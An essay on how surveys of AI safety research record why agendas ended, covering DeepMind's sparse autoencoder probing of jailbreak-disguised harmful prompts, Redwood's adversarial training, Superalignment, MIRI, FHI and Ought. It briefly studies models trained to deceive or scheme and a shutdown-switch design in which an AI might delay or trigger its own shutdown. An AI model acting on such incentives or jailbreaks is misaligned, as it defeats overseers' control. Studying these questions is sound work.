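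In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an experiment on detecting from a model's internal activity whether a user was asking for something harmful, even if the request was disguised. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers at one point in the model and learns the weights from labelled examples. The researchers compared it with probes that could use only one latent, or a few dozen at most.

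The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, because it learns from labels and a sparse autoencoder does not. They thought the autoencoder's latents might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

The model was a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying) to some of the harmful requests. They also put dangerous-sounding text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count its words. They kept two jailbreaks and two of the harmless instructions out of the training set and used them, along with prompts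 from other collections, in a test of 3,850 unfamiliar prompts.

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | Perfect score (1.0) | Nearly perfect (0.999) |
| One latent | Much worse; failed to fit the training examples | Worse, though close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |
| Linear probe on the activity as rebuilt by the autoencoder | About 0.002 lower | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

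The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. The last row suggests that the autoencoders were losing information the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, since the same kind of probe did worse on their reconstruction than on the original. The researchers suspected that their autoencoders had seen too little real conversation, so they trained some from scratch on chat data and adjusted others with it. Both approaches helped, but the adjusted autoencoders closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

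Smith and his co-authors found this disheartening but wrote that it alone would not have changed their plans. Other groups' negative results in probing models, removing knowledge from them and steering their behaviour also influenced the decision. Most of the clear successes they knew of came from narrow or contrived settings. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which the autoencoders beat simpler methods.

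The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders for the time being but continued to use them as a tool. It planned to work on comparing models before and after fine-tuning, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering. The researchers guessed that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, but they didn't call the method useless and said they might return to it if somebody made progress on its main problems.

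### How well the evidence supports the decision

The experiment is strong evidence about one task. Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the result, with different implications for continuing the work. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. The autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, and better training might fix this. Or they may have represented accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, so that training a probe did not favor the meaningful ones. The researchers suspected a mixture of these and found it hard to draw a clear conclusion.

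The comparison also slightly understated what the autoencoders could do. One latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting punctuation. The researchers might never have noticed this problem without the autoencoders. They corrected it and other differences before the final comparison, and the linear probe benefited from the correction too.

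However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also detect such accidental patterns. When they tested probes on a wide range of datasets, sparse autoencoders rarely did better than other methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same project, the researchers said they had wanted the autoencoders to do better, but were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. These findings support DeepMind's decision, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the paper and the DeepMind post.

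A later test addressed the lack of a list of true concepts by using artificial data whose correct features the researchers knew. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features. The same designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, so they could reconstruct it fairly well while missing most of its features. Real models may be different, but the result makes it less likely that DeepMind's team was simply unlucky in its choice of task.

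The reason doesn't look self-serving either. DeepMind's team had published a large set of sparse autoencoders for others to use, and had little to gain from reporting that they were disappointing. A team that wants to change direction may find negative results more persuasive, but this one published its numbers and described the weaknesses of its experiment.

### What the 2025 edition kept of the decision

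Arb Research linked to the post under both DeepMind's outputs and the critiques of sparse coding, so readers of either list can learn of the decision from the title and follow the link to find the reason. Few other decisions to stop work are as easy to trace in any edition.

One of the entry's five critiques came from a leading team in the area explaining its decision to cut back and move on, but nothing in the entry indicates this. Readers may assume that this critique is an outsider's objection to a method that its users still believe in.

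A reader who compares the editions can find other signs of the change. In 2024, technicalities and colleagues listed Rajamanoharan, Arthur Conmy and Nanda, who all co-wrote the DeepMind post, among the people working on sparse coding. None of the three is listed in 2025. Over the same period the staff estimate rose from 10–50 to 50–100, so the compilers evidently thought the agenda as a whole was growing.

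The list of outputs makes DeepMind's change of direction harder to see. On the edition's website, the *Sparse Coding* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 43 outputs, one fewer than in the main post. Seventeen of them share at least one author with the DeepMind post, and Nanda is an author of 12, though some of these papers may date from before the decision. The list also includes negative results such as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so its length doesn't show that the method is succeeding.

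Other titles in the same list suggest the opposite. One says that sparse autoencoders are good for steering "If You Select the Right Features", and another says that they can improve the removal of knowledge from models. DeepMind's team had cited discouraging results in both areas. Knowing about this disagreement would help a newcomer, but she would have to reconstruct it from the titles.

The team's new directions have entries too, but the sparse coding entry doesn't refer to them. The entry on model diffing, which compares versions of a model, names Nanda and refers readers to sparse coding. The pragmatic interpretability entry from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists a later statement of the team's approach, written by six of the post's eight authors and two others, but doesn't mention the decision about sparse autoencoders. Adding "DeepMind's team has moved mostly to pragmatic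 interpretability" under sparse coding would have connected these entries.

### Three earlier accounts of disappointing research

MIRI's 2017 research directions are a harder case, because the institute explained that they had failed but kept most of the work private. MIRI wanted to find new foundations for AI that would make a system's thinking easier to understand and direct than a neural network's. In its 2018 description of the programme, it said it would no longer publish results by default.

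In December 2020, the institute published an update in which Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the part of this work he had been most excited about had largely failed. Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. According to the update, progress had also been too slow given how soon the institute thought advanced AI might arrive.

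MIRI relied on donations, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the failure. But outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right without seeing the work. Readers can learn from the account that experienced researchers tried this general approach for about three years and gave up, but not how to avoid their particular mistakes or judge whether a different attempt could succeed.

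The first shallow review came out almost three years after MIRI's 2020 update. The graveyard in *Appendices to the live agendas* lists neither the 2017 directions nor the update. Its only entry for a MIRI team, "MIRI youngbloods", is about a later group. The omission is surprising, because MIRI had publicly posted its explanation and the directions ended within the five years in which, according to Leech, the live agendas changed completely.

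Redwood Research published much more about its first big project, an attempt begun in 2021 to build a system that would continue a piece of fiction without ever describing an injury. A fictional injury was a safe stand-in for a real catastrophe. If the researchers could make this one kind of failure extremely rare, the same techniques might help stop a more capable AI from doing something disastrous.

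The main technique was adversarial training. A classifier rejected continuations that seemed to contain an injury. People searched for injuries that the classifier missed, sometimes with software that suggested which words to change, and the researchers trained the classifier on those examples. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and his colleagues reported that the time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

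Doubling the time an attacker needs is an improvement, but the goal was a system in which no one could find failures. In September 2022, about four months after the paper, Redwood published a more critical account. The researchers still saw failures in random samples, and adversarial training had not made them less common. They thought better choices during training might have changed the outcome, so they didn't claim to have shown that the approach can't work. Redwood added a note to its original announcement saying the tone had been too positive.

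This explanation is easier to trust because it corrects Redwood's own earlier, more favourable account. Later researchers can also follow it up in specific ways, such as testing whether a different training process lowers the rate of random failures. Redwood's next large projects were in interpretability, and it then worked on AI control.

The "defunct harmlessness finetunes" that Leech mentioned in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* are probably the same project. "Defunct" is accurate, but Leech doesn't explain why the project ended or include the more interesting conclusion that the researchers didn't consider their negative result decisive.

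Leech did better with the small MIRI group led by Vivek Hebbar, which studied the sharp left turn. In October 2023, a few months after leaving, former member Thomas Kwa published a dialogue with former colleagues about the experience. The group had produced less than its members hoped. Kwa talked largely about working conditions. He said the questions were abstract, with few ways to tell whether an answer was right, and that the group had difficulties with secrecy and with communication between senior and junior researchers.

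Problems like these don't show whether the research question was a good one. A group with clearer feedback and fewer secrets might make more progress on it, while a newcomer who shared Kwa's doubts about such abstract work might prefer to start with experiments. Kwa took part in the events he described, and his former supervisors might have weighed the difficulties differently. But several participants contributed to the dialogue, so it is more than one person's complaint.

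Less than two months later, Leech listed the postmortem among the group's outputs in the 2023 edition, but the next edition left out the group and therefore the link.

### When an organisation ends the work

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured as of that announcement. In December 2023 the team published its first major result, on weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers used a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to supervise the training of GPT-4. This setup stood in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 to about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability.

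The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had become less important than new products. OpenAI, however, told reporters that it was integrating the group's members more closely into its other research to help the company meet its safety goals.

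Leike had left after a dispute and soon joined a competitor, Anthropic, so he had reasons to describe his former employer unfavourably. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the end of a prominent safety team as a reorganisation. In the same month, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the computing power it was promised, which supports one of Leike's claims. The early end of the four-year programme also fits his account better, because nobody claimed that the team had finished its task or found that it couldn't be done.

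Some evidence supports OpenAI's version as well. Arb Research lists several safety teams at the company in 2025 and 13 outputs, including work on training models not to scheme, so safety research clearly continued. But the compilers found no public alignment agenda, only one researcher's personal views. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything", and warn that the company is hard to treat as a single agent. If they are right, a company statement may not explain why particular researchers stopped working on a particular problem.

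The graveyard of the 2024 edition leaves out both explanations, but a reader supplied part of one in the comments, citing press coverage that Leike had accused OpenAI of failing to meet its promises on computing power. This goes slightly further than Leike's own statement, in which he complained of shortages but didn't mention the promised fifth. After technicalities and colleagues called the comment a "very fair observation", the discussion turned to whether the agenda survived elsewhere. Nobody suggested adding the reason to the entry.

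Part of the agenda survived. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) lists four outputs, three researchers and an estimated staff of two to 20. The 2024 entry named Leike and Collin Burns, who led the original experiment at OpenAI, but the 2025 entry names neither. It also doesn't mention Superalignment, so a newcomer can read about the method without learning that the team behind it broke up for a reason other than its results.

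The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years at the University of Oxford. Its researchers had studied how humanity might survive and benefit from powerful technologies, and had done some of the earliest academic work on the risks of advanced AI. In a statement on its website, the institute blamed the closure on growing administrative difficulties with its host, the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

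Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the institute, gave a longer explanation of the closure in its final report. He thought that the institute's fast and flexible way of working had fitted badly with the university's procedures, and he accepted that it had put too little effort into its relations with the faculty. Oxford told the press only that it had decided to close the institute after one of its regular reviews of how it organised research. It praised the institute's contribution and expected related work to continue elsewhere in the university.

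These accounts differ mostly in how much they explain. Some press coverage also connected the closure with the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, who had apologised in January 2023 for a racist email he wrote in the 1990s. The controversy may have affected the final decision, but it can't have caused a hiring freeze that began in 2020. Neither side said the institute's research had failed, so someone who finds an unfinished FHI project could reasonably take it up. The entry in the 2024 graveyard, however, gives only the institute's initials.

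MIRI's agent foundations team had hoped that a mathematical theory of agency would help people build AI whose goals they could understand. MIRI moved away from this work because its leaders thought technical work on alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time. They gave this reason in a January 2024 strategy update, which made policy and public communication their main priorities, ahead of research. The agent foundations team left later that year.

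The 2024 edition leaves open why MIRI moved to policy. MIRI says that disappointment with the research and the urgency of policy both contributed. Its leaders thought the research was progressing too slowly for the time available, but they didn't say that anyone had refuted it. Someone who expects advanced AI to take 40 years could accept everything they wrote and still choose to work on agent foundations.

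Some members of the team continued the work independently, so they evidently thought it was still worth doing. The graveyard entry by technicalities and colleagues mentions this continuation in one sentence. The edition also names Sam Eisenstat, a former member, under natural abstractions, the study of whether different minds tend to form the same concepts. Elsewhere it describes MIRI as a governance organisation that is now out of scope and refers readers to its recent work. The edition therefore records the change of direction but not the argument for it.

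With Ought, the compilers came closest to admitting that they didn't know the reason. Ought's early experiments split hard questions among people who each saw only one part. Later it used language models instead of people, and it developed Elicit as a practical application. In September 2023, Elicit announced that it had separated from Ought to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and had raised $9 million from investors. The founders presented this as a way to expand.

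Ought's last research results make it less likely that the change of direction hid a failure, although a company that has just raised money has good reason to call such a change growth. *Iterated Decomposition*, published in January 2023, describes how Ought's researchers improved a language model's answers by finding the step where its reasoning went wrong and splitting it into smaller steps. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial rose from 25 to 65 per cent. This suggests that the research was still producing useful results when the organisation split, but the tests were small and used practical questions, so they don't show that the method would keep a very capable AI honest.

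Two months after the announcement, Leech wrote that the details of the spin-off were unclear. The legal change was public by then, but he may have meant what would become of Ought's safety research, which the announcement didn't settle. The 2024 edition quotes Elicit's claim that its main contributions to safety were improving people's reasoning and pioneering the supervision of an AI's process instead of its results. That edition doesn't mention Ought, and by 2025 Elicit had no live entry either.

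### The eight cases compared

The next edition did not state the reason in its own text in any of the eight cases, and it visibly linked to an explanation in only two. Both links were in fields meant for something else, one under critiques and the other under outputs. Every explanation was public between about two months and three years before the edition came out, so timing does not account for the omissions.

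The two linked explanations came from researchers who had posted about their own work on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where the compilers already looked for papers and posts. MIRI and Redwood also posted accounts there, but the reviews left those out, so being easy to find did not guarantee inclusion.

The table covers only endings that somebody explained, most of them famous. So it can't show how many agendas ended without explanation, or how often the reviews miss explanations of less prominent work.

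| Case | Reason offered | Who offered it | When, relative to the end of the work | Next edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's basic research on sparse autoencoders | Simpler methods did better on practical tasks | The team | With the decision | 2025: linked, as an output and a critique |
| MIRI's 2017 research directions | Too little hope of success; progress too slow | MIRI's leaders | With the decision | 2023: neither; not in the graveyard |
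| Redwood's adversarial training | Failures remained; training choices may have been poor | The researchers | About four months after the paper | 2023: neither; "defunct" in a live entry |
| Hebbar's group at MIRI | Few ways to check progress; secrecy and communication problems | Kwa and former colleagues | A few months after Kwa left | 2023: linked, as an output |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Leike: priorities and computing power. OpenAI: closer integration | A departing leader and the employer | Within days | 2024: neither; a partial reason in the comments |
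| Future of Humanity Institute | Institute: conflict with its faculty. Oxford: a review of research structures | The institute and the university | At the closure | 2024: neither |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | Research unlikely to succeed in time; policy more urgent | MIRI's leaders | Some months before the team left | 2024: neither; notes the move to policy |
| Ought's spin-off of Elicit | Expansion as a company | Elicit's founders | With the announcement | 2023: neither; "details unclear" |

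## What other kinds of survey keep about stopped work

In December 2020, MIRI gave up the research directions it had begun in 2017 and published its reasons. Leech left this out of the 2023 graveyard, but another writer had already covered it in a 2021 review for donors, which gave the date, the reason and what happened to the staff.

People have surveyed AI safety research for donors, newcomers and academic readers, and what a survey records about a stopped agenda depends a good deal on its audience. Three agendas are useful for testing this. Impact measures, which penalise an AI's side effects, and iterated amplification are from the graveyard in *Appendices to the live agendas*, and MIRI's agent foundations research is from the 2024 list.

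### Reviews for donors

The writer of the 2021 review, who goes by Larks, published one every year from 2016 to 2021. To help people decide where to donate, Larks compared each organisation's output for the year with its budget, much as an analyst might assess a company's shares. An entry typically covers the organisation's papers and Larks's opinions of them, staff changes, spending, and how long the organisation's reserves would last.

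Larks reported that MIRI was disappointed with the 2017 projects and was winding them down, and that most of its engineers had left as a result. No graveyard entry in the shallow reviews gives as much detail. The financial figures also show, as MIRI's own explanation doesn't, that a shortage of money is an unlikely reason for the end of the programme, since the institute had about $30 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend about $6 million in 2022.

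Larks also reported in the 2021 review that Oxford had barred the Future of Humanity Institute from raising funds, but didn't know why. The institute expected to resume fundraising in the new year, but it closed in April 2024, so donors who read the review had more than two years' warning.

The reviews record the three test agendas less clearly, because Larks arranged them by organisation. Agent foundations appears as active work at MIRI. Larks also tagged papers by subject, and "Amplification" was one of 21 tags in 2021, but Larks gave it to Barnes and Christiano's report on obfuscated arguments, which is about debate. The entry on OpenAI records that Christiano had left to found the Alignment Research Center, and the centre's entry describes its work as his agenda for scaling up human oversight. The entries don't show how much of his work on iterated amplification continued there.

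Impact measures had no tag, but they come up in Larks's comment on a paper that models an AI which pursues only some of the things people value and sacrifices the rest. Limiting the AI's impact is one possible remedy, but Larks objected that it works only if designers already know which things the AI's goal leaves out. This is a reason to doubt the approach, though Larks didn't claim that it had led anyone to stop working on it.

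In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, an admiring reader called summarising a year's research "a heroic undertaking" and thought judging it, as Larks did, was much harder.

### Narrative overviews

In January 2020 Rohin Shah, who ran a newsletter summarising new alignment papers, published *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. It linked to more than 300 articles, arranged by idea. Shah left out the names of authors and organisations so that readers could judge the arguments without relying on who had made them. All three test agendas were active at the time, and he explained how each was supposed to work.

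Shah described two leading proposals for impact measures. Relative reachability measures how an action changes the number of situations the AI could still bring about. Attainable utility preservation measures how the action changes the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Researchers had recently shown that the two use similar algorithms but measure different kinds of change. The main hope was that impact measures would add a layer of defence in case an AI's goals turned out to be wrong, but Shah warned that this could fail for several reasons.

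His account also explains the arrow in Leech's graveyard from impact measures to "power aversion", which would be hard to understand from the arrow alone. Some researchers had come to define an action's impact as the change it makes to people's ability to get what they want. A designer can't easily write down what people want, but power is useful for almost any goal, so penalising changes in power might work nearly as well.

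Shah treated iterated amplification as a class of methods. An amplification step makes a system more capable but slower, for instance by letting a person split a question into parts and pass them to copies of the system. A distillation step then trains a faster system to do roughly the same thing, and the two steps repeat. Shah counted recursive reward modelling as a member of this class because people make judgements with help from AI assistants, and developers use those judgements to train AIs that can help with harder tasks.

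This bears on a dispute in the comments on the 2023 edition, where a reader objected that Leech's arrow from iterated amplification to recursive reward modelling joined two different things. The arrow is reasonable on Shah's account, but it leads to only one member of a family and doesn't show what happened to the others. Shah also reported two doubts about iterated amplification. The best machine learning methods might need a structure that doesn't fit it, and critics thought some problems need a flash of insight or a view of the whole, which many small, separate steps can't supply. He hoped for informative evidence on the second doubt within a year, so a newcomer reading the review now at least knows which experiments to look up.

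Leech listed quantilizers without comment, but Shah described a specific limitation. When a quantilizer picks from the best fifth of a system's possible actions, an original risk of at most 1 per cent can rise to 5 per cent after one round and 25 per cent after two. After a third round the limit would be 125 per cent, so it would no longer constrain the risk. Researchers therefore can't safely use quantilizers to build a stronger system in repeated stages, which is how they hoped iterated amplification would work.

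Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland spent about 75 hours describing organisations and individual researchers for another overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). Its summary table has 24 rows but none for impact measures or iterated amplification, although recursive reward modelling appears under OpenAI. Most of the rows are organisations, so the layout may partly explain the omission.

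MIRI was still working on agent foundations when Larsen wrote. He admired the work but doubted that it would connect with the real world "in time for AGI", meaning before someone built an AI with abilities as general as a person's. MIRI's leaders gave much the same reason when they changed the institute's priorities in January 2024. Larsen's opinion doesn't establish why they made that decision, but it shows that the objection was being raised well before the team left.

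In 2024, technicalities and colleagues put Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight on the no-output list. Larsen and Lifland's 2022 table lists the agenda under Tamera Lanham's name and describes it as roughly one person's project for a summer, adding that others were working on the approach. A project that small can end because one person takes up something else, which makes an innocent explanation for the later lack of output more plausible. However, the agenda had two named researchers by 2023 and may have stopped for other reasons.

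### Counting papers

Academic surveys usually cover a body of literature, regardless of who wrote it or whether they still work on the subject. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey organised by technique, has a section on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind assistance games. Such a section can be an excellent account of an idea and stay accurate for years after the last researcher has moved on, because its authors never claimed that anyone was still working on the idea.

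Bibliometric studies, which measure a field by counting and sorting its publications, look better suited to detecting decline. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected papers, forum posts, newsletters, transcripts and wiki pages for *Understanding AI alignment research*. Their main analysis used 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. A language model converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and an algorithm then divided the texts into five clusters.

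The largest cluster, "alignment foundations", had 988 articles. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, whom Larsen and Lifland name as MIRI's agent foundations researchers, were among its most prolific authors, with 95 and 94 articles. Neither impact measures nor iterated amplification had its own cluster. Five clusters are too few to separate individual agendas, and Kirchner and colleagues warned that articles in one cluster need not share a research agenda. The number of clusters was also partly a matter of judgement.

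*A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, a forum summary of a survey of alignment research, calls an apparent decrease in arXiv papers "spurious". The survey's data at first showed a dramatic fall after 2019, while forum posts were increasing fast. The researchers suspected their own collection, which they had built by adding papers by hand to an older list. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from other papers that alignment researchers cite, and ran it over arXiv's main section for AI. This added 4,621 papers, and the fall became a rise as steep as the rise in forum posts.

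The correction relies on an imperfect classifier. Given one alignment paper and one paper that was merely cited, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four. It added more than six times as many papers as the researchers had started with, so some of the new growth may come from papers that don't belong. The fall was probably an error, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

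A percentage can mislead even when the collection is sound. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mainly asked how safety research deals with harm to Black people, and they found no safety paper whose abstract named Black communities. They also sorted the safety papers by subject. Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, which looks like a collapse.

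But there were 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the percentages represent about six papers and about eight. The agenda's share shrank by a factor of 29 because the total grew by a factor of 38. The counts don't show that MIRI's team left the institute between those two years. With numbers this small, a couple of misclassified papers would also change the result noticeably. When a second language model repeated the step that decides whether safety is central to a paper, its answers matched the first model's in 85 per cent of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance.

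Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers over the six years, of which 37 were on agent foundations. Kirchner and his colleagues used a broader category, which was the largest in their study. The difference comes largely from where each team looked. Kirchner and his colleagues found that theorists mostly post on the Alignment Forum, while Silva and Oduro counted only papers in the main programmes of conferences. In Silva and Oduro's data, a theorist who stopped submitting to conferences and posted on the forum instead would look like one who had given up the research.

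Even a real fall in the number of papers wouldn't show its cause, since the count would drop in the same way whether the research was refuted, lost its grant or was renamed.

Bibliometric studies of AI as a whole have the same problem. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that citations peaked in 2020 and then declined. It suggests that the pandemic may have disrupted research, or that papers published after 2020 may not have had time to collect citations, in which case there was no real decline. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) follows 150 topics, some of which lose popularity, and suggests only that the pattern "might be attributed to" the dominance of deep learning.

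Word counts also hide dates. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the academic literature, includes a word cloud that gives the most space to terms that are both frequent and distinctive. The cloud pools papers from different years, so terms from an agenda that stopped long ago can appear beside terms from one that has just begun.

The three test agendas fared as follows in the surveys that could have recorded their decline.

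| Survey | Impact measures | Iterated amplification | MIRI's agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larks, 2021 | No tag; an objection in a comment on one paper | A tag, and its author's change of employer | Live; the separate 2017 directions ended, with the reason |
| *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* | Live, with doubts | Live, with objections | Live, as "embedded agency" |
| Larsen and Lifland | No row | No row; a related method under OpenAI | Live, but perhaps too slow |
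| Kirchner and colleagues | No cluster | No cluster | Part of the largest cluster |
| Silva and Oduro | No category | No category | A falling share, but no fall in papers |

### Lists of research priorities

Laboratories, funders and workshop organisers also publish lists of the research they want to see. *AGI Safety* (Gleave, 2023), a talk at a workshop for researchers, listed four items: oversight, robustness, interpretability and governance. Iterated amplification would belong under oversight. If everyone stopped working on iterated amplification, oversight would remain a priority and the list would look the same.

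The talk adds to the evidence that debate was still an active agenda in late 2023. Less than two weeks after Leech put debate in the graveyard, Gleave presented it under its original name and told the audience that Sam Bowman would speak that day about work building on it.

Successive statements from one organisation can show which work has dropped out, though rarely why. Gleave gave Larsen and Lifland three examples of work at his organisation, FAR AI, in 2022: attacks on superhuman game-playing systems, tests of how well language models learn human values, and a prize for finding tasks on which larger models do worse. In the 2023 talk, which covered oversight, robustness and interpretability, he described the attacks in detail. His team's program could beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go-playing systems, in 72 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched far more deeply than it would need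 to against a person.

Gleave mentioned neither the tests nor the prize in that part of the talk. The prize's absence is unsurprising, since prize contests are meant to end. The tests may have finished, stalled or moved elsewhere, or he may not have had time for them. An introductory talk doesn't cover every project, and neither do most lists of priorities, which are meant to attract people to current work. MIRI's 2020 and 2024 updates are unusual in explaining what the institute had decided to drop.

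### When a survey stops

Larks's series ended after the 2021 review. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, Leech referred to "the late Larks reviews" without explaining what had happened to them. Larks had mentioned the demands of a job, and had so many conflicts of interest that readers were told to assume one for every organisation covered. Either might have ended the series, but Larks mentioned them as apologies and warnings, not as reasons for stopping. Readers can only guess why the reviews ended, as with most of the agendas in the graveyards.

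Larsen and Lifland's overview falls in the two-year gap between Larks's last review and Leech's first, and it helps date the end of at least one project. It lists adversarial training as part of Redwood Research's current work in 2022, and by November 2023 Leech was calling what was probably the same project "defunct". Neither survey gives the date the project stopped, but together they narrow it to about a year.

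Read alone, an old survey makes everything in it look active. The 2022 table still gives the Future of Humanity Institute about 20 people and Ought ten employees. A reader who notices the date can allow for this. That is harder on a wiki, because people expect its pages to be current and a neglected page looks much like one checked recently. According to a notice on Longterm Wiki, nobody has actively maintained the site since May 2026. Readers who see the notice know to look elsewhere for agendas that ended after that month, which they might otherwise assume were still active.

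A record can also outlast the people who began it. Kirchner and his colleagues complained that earlier catalogues of the field were out of date, and promised regular updates of their own analysis. They also released the texts they had collected, more than 50 million words, including 582 wiki entries that readers can consult even if the original sites disappear. In *AI Alignment Literature* (2022), a member of a volunteer group called Alignment Ecosystem Development reported that by September 2022, about three months after the paper, the group had taken on making the collection searchable. Someone with that collection could look up "impact measures" and read what researchers wrote at the time, including any doubts they expressed, even if no later compiler had noticed that the work had stopped.

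## What it would take to record why work stopped

Researchers often write down their doubts about an agenda while they are working on it, but many write nothing when they stop. To record the reason, someone has to ask them, decide how far to trust the answer, and put it where later readers will find it. This would add to the work of compiling the shallow reviews, whose 2025 draft already ran to about 80 pages.

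### Why reasons are hard to collect

The compilers are rarely specialists in what they cover, work from public information, and have an hour or two for each entry. A serious assessment would take much longer. A commenter on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* had written up an opinion of someone else's agenda about three times, and each one took "something like 100 hours" just to state the disagreement clearly, without resolving it. At that rate, assessing the 70 or so agendas of 2025 would take one person nearly four years of full-time work. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant towards an update of the 2023 edition, which at $50 an hour would pay for an assessment of one agenda.

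Recording a reason takes much less time than judging it. A researcher can explain in a sentence why she stopped, and a compiler only has to write it down and attribute it to her. Only ten of the 55 agendas on the 2023 main list had no clear live entry a year later. Two hours of emails and reading for each would take 20 hours in total, compared with 1,000 hours to assess all ten at the commenter's rate.

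Another exchange under the 2023 edition shows how a quick judgement can go wrong. Koen Holtman had proposed a design for an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI that earns more reward while running has a reason to delay being switched off, and one that earns more when off has a reason to hasten it. Holtman's design corrects the reward so that the AI expects the same total either way and has no reason to interfere. A reader spent "a good hour or two" on the paper and concluded that it didn't solve the problem. The reader thought Holtman had added a further reward for staying shut down without adjusting the correction to match, so the AI would gain by pressing its own switch. Holtman replied that if the reader were right, his simulation would have shown this behaviour and his proof could not have worked.

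The reader had spent about as long on one paper as the compilers spend on a whole agenda. A compiler who copied the reader's conclusion into an entry would have presented one side of an open dispute as a finding. Holtman also suggested that few people had followed up the paper because it contained a lot of dense mathematics. By then he was working on European AI policy and no longer had time to follow the forum's discussions of such theory.

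Researchers who have moved on gain little by explaining why they stopped. A new paper can help them get a job or a grant, while an account of a disappointing project mostly helps strangers and may embarrass former colleagues. They may also have had several reasons at once. A researcher might stop because the results were weak, her grant was running out and she had a better job offer. If she hopes to apply to the same funder again, she has a reason to mention the job first.

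Listing a project as abandoned can also harm the person running it, particularly if the listing is wrong and she is applying for money to continue. In 2024, technicalities and colleagues stopped using the term "prosaic alignment" in their survey, partly because they thought a survey should name things in ways "that the people covered would endorse". Few researchers would endorse having their work listed under "graveyard". The compilers also wrote that they don't comment on quality, which makes it hard to say that an agenda produced poor results unless the researchers have said so themselves.

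One reader of the 2023 edition expected such a clear picture of the field to be rare, because updates take a lot of effort and the list was now "subject to optimization pressure". Once funders and newcomers rely on a list, the people on it have a motive to influence how it describes them. That motive would be especially strong for an entry explaining why they stopped work.

### What readers have proposed

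Several readers thought that researchers should describe their own work. The reader who suggested a community wiki in 2023 worried about who would decide which contributions were legitimate. The other proposal from that year was a directory of agendas, each described in one to five pages and owned by a researcher. A coordinator would find new owners when necessary. With this directory, the person most likely to know why work stopped could record the reason. But an owner who has dropped an agenda has little reason to keep its page current, and a new owner might not know why the old one left.

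The reader who proposed the directory offered to help and said they might try to build it if nobody else did. The next two editions were still lists written by the compilers. LessWrong already had a wiki with edit histories and comment sections, and another commenter wrote that the site was considering more general wiki pages. The difficulty was getting anyone to notice them.

At least one site of this kind already existed. People from AI Plans replied that their site collected research agendas and let readers comment on the agendas' strengths and weaknesses. They also ran regular competitions in criticising agendas, with judges including Nate Soares of MIRI. Leech had listed the site among earlier surveys, with the note "mostly irrelevant". The site's comments could help a reader see why an agenda might fail, but they are not evidence of why its researchers stopped working on it.

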